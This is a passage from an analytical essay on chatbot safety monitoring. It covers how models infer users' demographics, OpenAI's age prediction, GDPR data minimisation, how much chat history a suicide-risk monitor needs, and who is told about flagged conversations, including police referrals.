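|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the largest group | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Older statistical classifier, whole history | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Language model, first 5% of history | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Language model, whole history | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Most of the signal for country and gender was in the first 5% of a history, which is 50 messages for someone who has written 1,000. Zaman and Garimella didn't test shorter extracts, so even fewer messages might be enough. Limiting a monitor to a few dozen messages may therefore do little to prevent these two inferences. More history didn't always help, since the model identified the country correctly for 94% of Brazilians from the first quarter of their messages but for only 81% from all of them.

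The model guessed gender correctly 76% of the time, only 10 percentage points better than always guessing "male", since 66% of the donors were men. For age, it barely beat the older classifier, which relied on features such as word frequencies and sentence length. Most Brazilians can also be identified by their use of Portuguese, without any subtle inference.

In a group of 212 Indian donors, the model also inferred education (F1 0.78), religion (0.71), income (0.56) and how people had voted in 2024 (0.52). The same people's Google and YouTube searches revealed more about their religion and income than their chats did, but less about their age, education and vote. The survey also asked about caste, but Zaman and Garimella refused to have a model predict it because they feared this would help legitimize automated caste profiling.

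The donors were online workers, younger and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. None of the age brackets went below 18, so the results don't measure how well a model would distinguish a 15-year-old from an adult. Llama-3.3 is also old by now, and newer models could well infer more, although some might refuse to try.

### Who the model got wrong

The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for a few others. It classified only 56 of the 697 men as women. It identified the correct age group for about a third of people aged 35 to 44 and for none of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

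Errors about country were just as uneven. The model named the correct country for 95% of the Indian users and 75% of the Nigerians, but the wrong one for about half of the Pakistanis. Of roughly 200 country errors across all the donors, 113 placed people in the United States or the United Kingdom, and another 60 or so placed them in India.

To find out why, Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations the model had written for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with Americans, and current interests with the young. For example, it put people over 45 who discussed 3D modeling software in a younger age bracket. A model's explanation doesn't always show how it reached its answer, but the errors fit these stereotypes.

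These errors could do serious harm if a monitor's thresholds depended on demographics. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of people in danger at its normal threshold and 80% at a lower one, and the provider uses the lower threshold for women. If the monitor misclassifies half of the women as men, it flags only about 70% of the women in danger. The misclassified women would disproportionately be those who write about programming or finance. The monitor would also mistakenly apply the lower threshold to about 8% of the men, causing more false alarms among them. A special threshold for people over 45 would have reached none of the 59 who needed it.

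A wrong guess about a user's country can matter even if the threshold is the same for everyone. If the system guesses that a suicidal user in Lahore is in the United States, it may suggest an American crisis line. The provider might not notice these errors from the overall scores, because good results for a large group can hide bad results for a small one.

### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI already uses one such inference, a prediction of the user's age, to decide which protections an account gets. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced the plan and said it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. The rollout began in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is usually active, their usage patterns over time, and their stated age.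 The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about.

The age prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. If it indicates that someone may be under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. This version limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, material that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. The account also stops showing ads. OpenAI notifies the user by email and in the app, and the account settings show the user's age category. The user can therefore find out about a mistake, which would be much harder if a monitor had silently guessed their gender or religion.

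An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version has to provide more data to correct the error. Persona, an outside company that checks ages, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. The ID must show the person's full name, date of birth and photograph. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, not the images. Adults can also skip the check and keep using the teen version.

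These limits reduce the loss of privacy, but an adult whose topics and hours resembled a teenager's still has to show their face or passport to another company to regain full access. Adults who don't want OpenAI to guess their age can take the same check, if it is available for their account, or email the company to object. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in teen mode and worried that correcting the error would invade their privacy. The trade publication Biometric Update criticized OpenAI for calling the selfie check "identity-verification" without plainly mentioning biometrics or facial recognition. People who tell a chatbot something they have told nobody else may be especially reluctant to prove who they are.

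*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes a less intrusive way to prove age. With reusable age tokens, people verify their age on their own device and send each service only a signal such as "over 18". If OpenAI accepted these tokens, an adult misclassified as a minor could correct the error without uploading a selfie or a passport.

### How often the age predictions are wrong

OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week.

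No comparable figure exists for adults classified as minors, although they are the ones who may have to prove their age. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, perhaps 900 million of them adults, so each percentage point of error would affect about nine million adults. At an error rate of 10%, the system would put about 90 million adults in teen mode, slightly more than the 88 million minors it classified correctly.

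OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. That should reduce the number of minors it misses but increase the number of adults it misclassifies. Tests in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, suggest that the system can still fail badly at identifying minors. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The tests don't provide an error rate, because the accounts lacked the long histories of real ones and the testers may not have kept a teenager's hours. But they show that telling the chatbot your age may not be enough to change how the service treats you.

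An earlier audit, *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, found the same gap between what chatbots can infer and what companies do about it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, it ran 1,050 experiments on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, many of which simulated children aged 5 to 11. When the messages stated an age or school grade, the chatbots estimated the user's age with 93% to 99% accuracy. When the messages contained only hints, such as a homework question or a favorite TV show, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the chat went on.

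None of the chatbots blocked a child, although their providers' policies generally barred children under 13. Some said that the user wasn't a child while replying with emojis and slang. Companies have a legal reason not to find out which users are children, because US rules on children's data apply to a general-audience service only once it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13.

### Asking, inferring, or leaving demographics out

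The best argument for asking users is that they then know what they have disclosed. Robin can answer, refuse, or correct the answer later. In terms of contextual integrity, Robin is the sender and chooses to pass on the information. Asking also avoids stereotypes, because if a 50-year-old programmer says she is a woman, the model doesn't have to guess her gender from assumptions about who writes code. And the question can be narrow. If the chatbot asked, "Are you a student there, or do you work there?", Robin's reply would settle what "my class" means without anyone building a profile.

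But children often lie about their age, because they can lose access if they tell the truth. Inferring age can identify a 13-year-old who signed up as an adult, without requiring documents from everyone. This is a strong argument for inference when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to undo, as when an adult temporarily loses access to violent role play. It is weaker when the guess might contribute to a police report. It also applies much better to age than to gender or religion, since users have little reason to lie to a chatbot about those, and it's unclear what protection guessing them would trigger.

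The case for leaving demographics out is that people who write the same thing should get the same treatment. Personal details can change how a model treats an identical request. In Yildirim's experiments, adding one sentence about a mental health condition made Claude Opus 4.5 refuse more harmless tasks. Leaving out age and gender might also lose little, since they were among the least helpful facts when Wu and colleagues gave facts to an assistant one at a time. Age is the main exception because some protections exist only for children.

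A monitor may infer a user's age and gender from the text of a conversation even if the provider deletes the fields for them. An evaluator can test for this with pairs of invented conversations that differ only in clues to the user's gender. If the risk scores differ consistently between the two versions, the monitor is using gender.

The evaluator should also compare recall and false positive rates across groups of real users, which requires knowing each user's group. Volunteers can supply this information, as Zaman and Garimella's donors did, so the provider doesn't have to infer it for everyone. False positive rates are fairly easy to compare because nearly all conversations are harmless. Recall is much harder to compare because suicidal users are so rare that a thousand volunteers might include only one or two in a given week. An evaluator would need a far larger sample or simulated conversations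 to find out whether the monitor misses a larger share of suicidal women than of suicidal men.

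## Choosing the least context that does the job

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits companies to the personal data they need, which restricts how much of a user's history a monitor may read. It has applied since 2018 and protects people in the EU even when the company is American. The United States has no general federal law like it, but an evaluator can still ask whether a monitor needs the data it reads, wherever the user lives.

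### What the GDPR requires

The data minimization rule in Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's purpose. The word "adequate" gives context-rich monitoring some support, because if a monitor reads too little to judge anyone correctly, it processes personal data without achieving that purpose.

Article 5 also requires purpose limitation. A company must state a specific purpose when it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible one. "Keeping people safe" is too vague, because it could justify reading almost anything. "Showing a crisis line to users who describe a plan to kill themselves" is specific enough to test and doesn't cover a search for people who might commit fraud.

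Robin, the invented user, wrote last week's messages to get advice. Whether the provider may reuse them for monitoring depends partly on how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is, what could happen to Robin, and the setting in which Robin shared them. Considering the setting means considering what users expect, which is also the starting point of contextual integrity. A provider that clearly announced the monitoring at sign-up can argue that safety was one of its purposes from the start.

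The company also needs a legal basis for monitoring, most likely legitimate interest. The interest must be genuine, the processing must be necessary for it, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. Children's interests count especially heavily, and users have a right to object. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised checking whether a company could pursue the same interest less intrusively, including with less personal data. Another legal basis, protecting someone's life, suits an emergency call about one person much better than routine checks on everyone.

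Using health data is harder to justify. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. A suicide risk score is very likely health data, even though a program inferred it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that ordinary data counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals something sensitive, such as a spouse's name, which can reveal sexual orientation. In 2023 it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Almost all long chat histories would contain at least one sensitive item.

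None of the exceptions fits a general suicide monitor well. Users can give explicit consent, but then the monitor can't cover those who refuse. The exception for saving a life applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and most people thinking about suicide are able to. A third exception, for substantial public interest, needs a basis in EU or national law. British law has such a provision for protecting children and adults at risk, and it can apply when an organization can't reasonably be expected to get consent.

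These rules have already changed how companies monitor. In 2017, Facebook introduced software to detect suicidal posts but left out the EU. Three years later, Instagram brought part of the system to Europe, where the software could hide posts about self-harm, but human reviewers could consider a post for further help only if another user had reported it. The BBC reported at the time that regulators might treat human review of unreported posts as a mental health assessment.

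Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A softer reply from the chatbot probably has no such effect, but an automatic report to the police would. Adding a human reviewer doesn't always take the decision outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A provider whose reviewers approve nearly every flag could therefore still be covered.

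Under the GDPR, a company must complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to be high-risk. The company has to describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and explain how it will reduce them. EU regulators' guidelines from 2017 list nine signs of high risk, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. A context-rich suicide monitor meets at least six, because it scores people, watches them systematically, uses sensitive data, operates on a large scale, combines data from different sources and covers vulnerable people. Companies don't have to publish these assessments under the GDPR, so users usually can't check whether the provider considered a monitor that reads less.

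### What the proposed amendments would change

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but they are not yet law. The member states' governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has a position too. Parliament's position was expected in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article for the German site netzpolitik.org. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the center-right EPP, was divided.

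The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Under that definition, an outside company that ran a classifier on chats with names replaced by codes might have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' governments rejected this change. Their negotiating position would also allow more use of sensitive data for training AI models, with safeguards.

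Another of the Commission's proposals, according to a discussion note from the Council of the EU, would let companies rely on legitimate interest for the "development and operation" of AI systems. A safety classifier is an AI system, so this could cover running a monitor as well as training one. The governments' version focuses on training and, Rudl writes, keeps both the existing legal basis and the right to object. Under either version, a company that relies on legitimate interest must show that the processing is necessary, so these proposals wouldn't settle how much history a monitor may read.

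The Commission also proposed changes to Article 22 that would make automated decisions easier to justify. The governments' first draft appeared to drop these changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the decision.

The only relevant change that has taken effect is a set of amendments to the EU's separate AI Act, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The amendments include a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. They may help a provider test whether its monitor makes more mistakes about one ethnic or religious group than another, but they don't authorize the provider to use religion or ethnicity to score people's risk.

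### When more data always helps a little

A year of chats will usually contain a few useful clues that a month of chats doesn't. If every small gain were enough to justify using more data, a company could call any amount necessary.

In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a legitimate interest only if the company can't reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. A provider could use this test to defend a very intrusive monitor. If reading everyone's history finds even a few more people in danger, a monitor that reads less is less effective.

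This argument puts too little weight on the word "reasonably" and leaves out the balancing of interests that comes after necessity. The court has also refused to treat usefulness as sufficient. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, it held that data minimization prevents Meta from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type, even though old data presumably still helped Meta choose ads. Preventing suicide is a far better reason to process data than selling ads, so a court might well let a safety monitor use more of it, but the provider would still have to explain why it needs chats from three years ago.

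Courts haven't said how large a gain must be to justify more data. Computer scientists have tried to make that judgment measurable.

### Adding context in steps

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) defines data minimization in terms of performance, so that a system should use no more data about people than it needs to do its job acceptably well. The researchers tested this on recommendation systems by withholding parts of users' records and measuring how much worse the recommendations became. The loss was often small, but it varied between users, so a system could satisfy a minimization rule on average while serving some of them badly. The paper distinguishes a global standard, based on average performance, from a per-user standard, which requires adequate performance for each person.

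A monitor could similarly have high average recall while missing most people who hint at distress rather than describe it. Recommendations are also much easier to test than suicide detection, because a film service soon learns whether someone liked a film, but a provider may never find out whether a user it didn't flag was in danger.

In *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, Shanmugam, Diaz and colleagues (2022) turned the principle into a rule for when to stop collecting data. They fitted a curve to a system's performance as the amount of data grew, used it to predict the benefit of collecting more, and stopped when the predicted benefit fell below a set value. The rule relies on prediction because a company can't limit the data it processes if it must first process all of it to show that some is unnecessary.

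For a monitor, let Gₖ be its performance with k levels of context and τ the smallest gain that would justify another level. The evaluator stops at level k if:

Gₖ₊₁ − Gₖ < τ

In practice, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write down one specific purpose and what will happen after a flag.
2. Choose a measure, such as recall at a fixed false positive rate, and set τ before seeing any results. A provider that sets it afterward can choose a value that justifies the monitor it already has.
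3. Collect labeled conversations from volunteers or simulated users, and score them using only single messages.
4. Add the next least intrusive level and score the same conversations again. A sensible order is the rest of the conversation, short notes about earlier warning signs, full earlier chats, and then facts from a profile.
5. Stop when the next level brings less than τ. First check the level after it too, because some information helps only in combination. Robin's age says little without the phrase "my class".
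6. Compare recall across groups of users at the chosen level.
7. Repeat the test when the classifier changes, since a better one may need less context.

The test needs many real cases. Suppose it includes 400, and with an extra level of context the monitor finds 30 it had missed but misses 10 it had found. Recall rises by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If τ is 4 points, the evaluator can't be confident that the gain is large enough. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a random sample would need about 267,000 people to include 400 real cases, which is why step 3 doesn't rely on random users.

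The steps above choose one level of context for everyone, but the amount needed may vary from person to person. Cuong Tran and Ferdinando Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, let a program request a person's details one at a time and stop once further details were unlikely to change its prediction. In some tests, predictions were as accurate with about 10% of a person's information as with all of it. Those tests used records with separate fields, such as age and income, so the figure doesn't carry over to chats. But the same approach would let a monitor close one case after reading the user's message, and open the user's history in another case where the message was worrying.

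Using less data doesn't guarantee privacy, though. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Tran and colleagues, 2024) found that datasets trimmed in this way could still allow someone to identify people or reconstruct missing details. Zaman and Garimella found that a model could infer most users' country from 5% of their history, which is a reason for the same caution about chats. An evaluator should therefore measure what the monitor can infer at the chosen level of context, as well as count the messages it reads.

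### A million users and three monitors

The following example compares three monitors over one week. The detection rates are invented, because no provider publishes real ones. Of 1,000,000 users, 1,500 are at risk of suicide and 998,500 are not.

One monitor reads each message in isolation. It finds 60% of the users at risk (900 people) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (9,985 people).

Another monitor reads every user's history. Its recall is 85% and its false positive rate is 0.5%, so it finds 1,275 people at risk and wrongly flags about 4,990 others.

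A two-stage monitor first runs a deliberately sensitive check on single messages, which flags 90% of the people at risk (1,350) and 5% of everyone else (49,925). It then opens the histories of these 51,275 people to decide which flags to keep. It keeps 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, which leaves 1,215 people at risk and about 4,990 others flagged.

| Monitor | Histories opened | People at risk found | People wrongly flagged | Precision |
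|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 0 | 900 | 9,985 | 8% |
| Everyone's history | 1,000,000 | 1,275 | about 4,990 | 20% |
| Two stages | 51,275 | 1,215 | about 4,990 | 20% |

If human reviewers read every flagged conversation, a monitor that reads everyone's history mistakenly sends them the chats of about 5,000 fewer people a week than a single-message monitor does. It also finds 375 more people at risk. But protecting those users' privacy from employees requires a program to read the histories of a million people, nearly all of whom the single-message monitor would not have flagged.

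How good that exchange is depends on how much harm automated reading does. The previous sections gave reasons to think it does some, since the program can infer facts users never disclosed and users who know about it may confide less. If it did no harm, the provider should have the program read every history, because that would find the most people.

The two-stage monitor spares the same 5,000 people by opening about a twentieth of the histories. Compared with the single-message monitor, it opens about 160 histories for each additional person it finds. Opening everyone's history instead finds only 60 more people and opens another 948,725 histories, or about 15,800 for each additional person. Under the stopping rule, few plausible values of τ would justify that step.

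Sixty people at risk in a single week is still a serious number, and a provider that reads less has to accept missing them. But by the break-even formula for people who fall silent (1 − r₀/r₁), the gain from reading more would disappear if 4.7% of users at risk stopped revealing that risk because the provider reads everyone's history. The actual share who would do so is unknown.

The advantage of two stages also shrinks over time. If the first stage wrongly selected a new random 5% of harmless users every week, about 93% of them would have their history opened at least once in a year. In practice it would often select the same people, such as crime novelists and nurses, so the share would be lower, but those people's histories would be opened repeatedly. A provider can reduce this exposure by letting the second stage read only recent chats, or by deleting old ones.

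### What the first stage misses

A two-stage monitor can never find more people than its first stage selects. In the example, the first stage misses 150 of the 1,500 people at risk, and no improvement to the second stage can recover them.

These 150 are mostly people whose individual messages look harmless, so they are unlikely to be a random tenth, and they are the people for whom a history would help most. Robin could be one of them. The first stage would check only an ordinary question about when the building empties on Fridays, so the monitor would never open the chat from ten days earlier about how a school attacker got inside.

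Suppose 100 of the 1,500 people can be recognized only by combining conversations. The first stage can't distinguish them from anyone else, so it selects about 5% of them, or five people. A monitor that reads every history might find most of the 100. The two-stage monitor's overall recall of 81% would hide this failure, so an evaluator should test such cases separately.

Lowering the first threshold would select a few more of them, but most of the additional histories it opened would belong to people who are not at risk. Letting the first stage read the whole current conversation is less intrusive than opening histories, and it would reveal Robin's humiliation, though not the question about the attacker.

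OpenAI's safety summaries, the short notes ChatGPT carries forward about earlier warning signs, could partly close the gap. If the chat about the attacker had led to a note, the first stage could read it alongside the question about Fridays without opening the full chat. But a note would exist only if the earlier chat had looked worrying at the time. When neither conversation is alarming alone, only a monitor that reads both can connect them.

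A provider can estimate how many people the first stage misses by running the second stage on the full histories of volunteers the first stage didn't select. If the second stage finds almost nobody, the provider has good evidence that it doesn't need to read everyone's history. If it finds many, the case for reading more is much stronger.

### How many users are at risk

The example's figure of 1,500 people at risk per million users matches OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15%, which is still the latest published rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new rate. If the rate hasn't changed, about 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

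At that scale, even the better monitors in the example would produce about 5.6 million flags a week, about 4.5 million of them wrong. If each flag took five minutes to review, the work would require nearly 12,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the messages it has to read. One woman in the report used to feel that her job was reading people's diaries. A provider with a small team has to answer most flags automatically or raise the threshold for human review and miss more people in danger.

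The 0.15% figure is itself uncertain, because any detection tool used for the estimate also makes mistakes. If p is the share of users the tool flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate, the true prevalence π is:

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a tool with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 0.15% of users. The true prevalence would then be about 0.06%, less than half the share it flagged. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimate for such errors.

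The figure also depends on what counts as being at risk. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's rate, but it covers a full year, one age group, and thoughts rather than plans, and it includes people who never told a chatbot about those thoughts. Still, the comparison shows that a monitor could find 85% of the users who reveal a plan and miss most people who have suicidal thoughts.

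Precision also falls when the monitor looks for a rarer risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A monitor for these signs would have a precision of about 11%, compared with 20% for suicide risk, if it had the same recall and false positive rate as the monitor that reads every history. Each risk therefore needs its own calculation, because a level of context that is justified for one may not be justified for another.

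Error rates also have to use the same unit as the prevalence. The rates in the example are per user per week. If a monitor instead wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of the harmless users who sent 50 messages that week.

Because the true prevalence is unknown, an evaluator should repeat the calculation with several values. If 0.03% of users were at risk, about 5% of the flags from the monitor that reads every history would be correct, compared with about 63% if 1% of users were at risk.

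## Deciding who sees a flagged conversation

Most of a suicide monitor's flags are likely to be wrong, and the harm a wrong flag does depends on who receives it. If it goes only to the chatbot, Robin, the invented user who asked when the building empties on Fridays, gets an unneeded crisis line number and perhaps feels misunderstood. If it goes to the police, officers may turn up at Robin's door.

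The table summarizes who can learn about a flag under OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT.

| Recipient | What they receive | When | Whether the user agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | The conversation, sometimes with notes about earlier warning signs | Signs of risk in this chat or recent ones | Only by accepting the terms |
| A human reviewer | The flagged material, the surrounding conversation and patterns of use | An automated flag | Only by accepting the terms |
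| A trusted contact | A notice that self-harm came up, with no chat details | Reviewers see a possible serious safety concern | Yes, and so did the contact |
| A parent | What they need to keep the teenager safe | Signs of acute distress, or a ban for violence | By linking accounts |
| The police | In two reported cases, the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies | An imminent and credible risk to others | Only by accepting the terms |

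Users consent most clearly to alerts sent to a trusted contact, who learns very little. They have the least say over police referrals, which can reveal months of messages. Someone planning a murder would be unlikely to consent to being reported, so a provider can't require consent for a referral. Only the danger can then justify the disclosure, so the provider needs good evidence of it.

### The chatbot and the reviewers

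The chatbot already has the current conversation, so a flag that only changes its reply reveals little, and the provider can set a low threshold for it. The chatbot can also ask what the user meant. It could ask Robin directly about thoughts of suicide, and the answer might be more informative than a month of old chats. Studies have generally found that asking people about suicide doesn't make them more suicidal. Asking works less well for violence, since someone planning an attack has a strong reason to lie.

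A human reviewer can catch the monitor's mistakes, but only by reading the private conversation. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and have a duty of confidentiality. Serious cases get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk, and mental health experts help with the hard ones.

Users learn of a ban and can appeal it, but OpenAI describes no notice to users whose cases reviewers dismiss. Those users may never learn that a stranger has read their chats. Telling them afterward would let them complain, but it might also frighten them away from the subject they had discussed.

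### A trusted contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name one other adult as a contact. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If the monitor later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation.

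A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short email, text or in-app message to tell them that self-harm came up in a worrying way, ask them to check in, and link to expert advice on how to talk about it.

This flow fits contextual integrity better than any of the others. The user chooses the recipient before a crisis, knows what that person will learn, and gets a warning before the alert is sent. But a user who sees the warning may stop typing when they most need a reply. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether doing so during a review would stop the alert.

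The people most at risk may have nobody to name as a contact. Others may be pressured into naming someone. A controlling partner, for example, could insist on being the contact and would then learn when the user was most vulnerable. OpenAI gave no error rate when it launched the feature, but acknowledged that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". A mistaken alert to a friend is embarrassing, but a phone call can usually clear it up.

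### Parents

Parental alerts about acute distress use a similar system but rest on weaker consent. The teenager consents by linking accounts with a parent, and a 15-year-old whose parents insist on the link has technically agreed to it, but not very freely. The alerts come by email, text message or push notification, and parents can't read the conversations.

OpenAI has since extended the alerts beyond distress. Since July 2026 it has told parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for temporary pauses (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The new alerts have a different purpose, which is to inform parents that their child broke a rule and may be dangerous. If Robin were 15 and OpenAI wrongly banned the account, Robin's parents might treat a bullied child as a suspect.

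Parents are often best placed to help, since they can take a child to a doctor, lock away medicine or call the school about bullying. But a teenager may be suicidal because of violence at home, or because they are gay and expect their parents to throw them out. Even an alert without any chat details can lead such parents to interrogate their child. A provider could let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, though a parent might reasonably object to someone else being told first.

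There is also doubt about whether the alerts work. Chakarian's *Los Angeles Times* article *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (October 2026) covered a report of such failures. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens that August, Torney and Radesky had welcomed the idea of a separate version for minors but asked for evidence that its protections work, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. An alert system that fails unnoticed could be worse than none if parents rely on it and watch less closely themselves.

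### The police

OpenAI's stated rule for adults allows police referrals only for an imminent and credible risk to others. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. A wrong guess about a user's age could affect whether the police are called.

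OpenAI reported more than 200 law enforcement referrals for the third quarter of 2026, about 15 a week, or one for every 66 million weekly users. The number could be this small because OpenAI sets a strict threshold, or because its monitor misses most threats. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists details OpenAI didn't give that someone would need to tell which is true: the countries or agencies involved, the number of threats against specific people, the number of arrests, and a figure for any earlier quarter.

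OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One was about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. The company told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

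OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymized examples and what the company calls relevant data. But OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing error rates or the number of referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger, but OpenAI can report that only if the police share their findings.

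Police can also approach the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026, along with 146 requests for the content of users' accounts. In the previous six months, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. These requests are separate from the referrals, which the company initiates.

### Three cases

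Seven months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's safety team flagged the killer's account for conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account but judged that the conversations fell below its threshold for referring them to the police. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do. OpenAI later said that it would report the account under its revised criteria, and that it had found a second account belonging to the killer.

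Those facts come largely from the company's own statements. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry*. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) states that the killer relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the attack. Neither claim has been tested at trial. It is also unclear what a report would have changed. The police already knew the household, had been there over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns that they later returned. They might have combined OpenAI's report with that history and acted, or they might only have visited again.

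OpenAI did report the analyst, a 25-year-old who worked for Goldman Sachs in Florida at the time. From March 2026, he wrote to ChatGPT about a former girlfriend, first about the breakup and then about killing her. He described a plan for a murder and suicide and wrote that he was tracking her schedule. OpenAI sent the FBI an emergency warning, according to an EFE wire story based on court papers and published by CNN Chile as *Estados Unidos*. The FBI passed two months of his messages to the sheriff's office, and deputies arrested him in May.

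In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill, and illegal use of a communication device. The judge gave him eight years of probation without entering a formal conviction. *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* (Lopez, 2026) reports that detectives had matched his chats to anonymous messages the woman had received. She hadn't gone to the police, partly because she hoped he would stop. His guilty plea establishes that he threatened her, but not that he would have attacked her. According to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, he told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

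The third case involves Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to an arrest report, a woman in Florida wrote on September 26, 2026, that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that Anthropic's system flagged the statements and the company's reviewers told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She faces a felony charge, and the court scheduled her arraignment for November 2. The record does not establish whether she meant the threat. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

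The charge may require a court to decide whether people who write to a chatbot are sending their words to anyone. TechSpot explains that the Florida statute covers written threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A threat in a paper diary wouldn't normally qualify. If an Anthropic reviewer was the only other person who could see her words, the monitoring that uncovered the threat may also be part of what made it a crime.

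Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". OpenAI's stated reason for referrals does not include harm to property. Users can learn from a policy this broad that a report is possible, but not what would trigger one.

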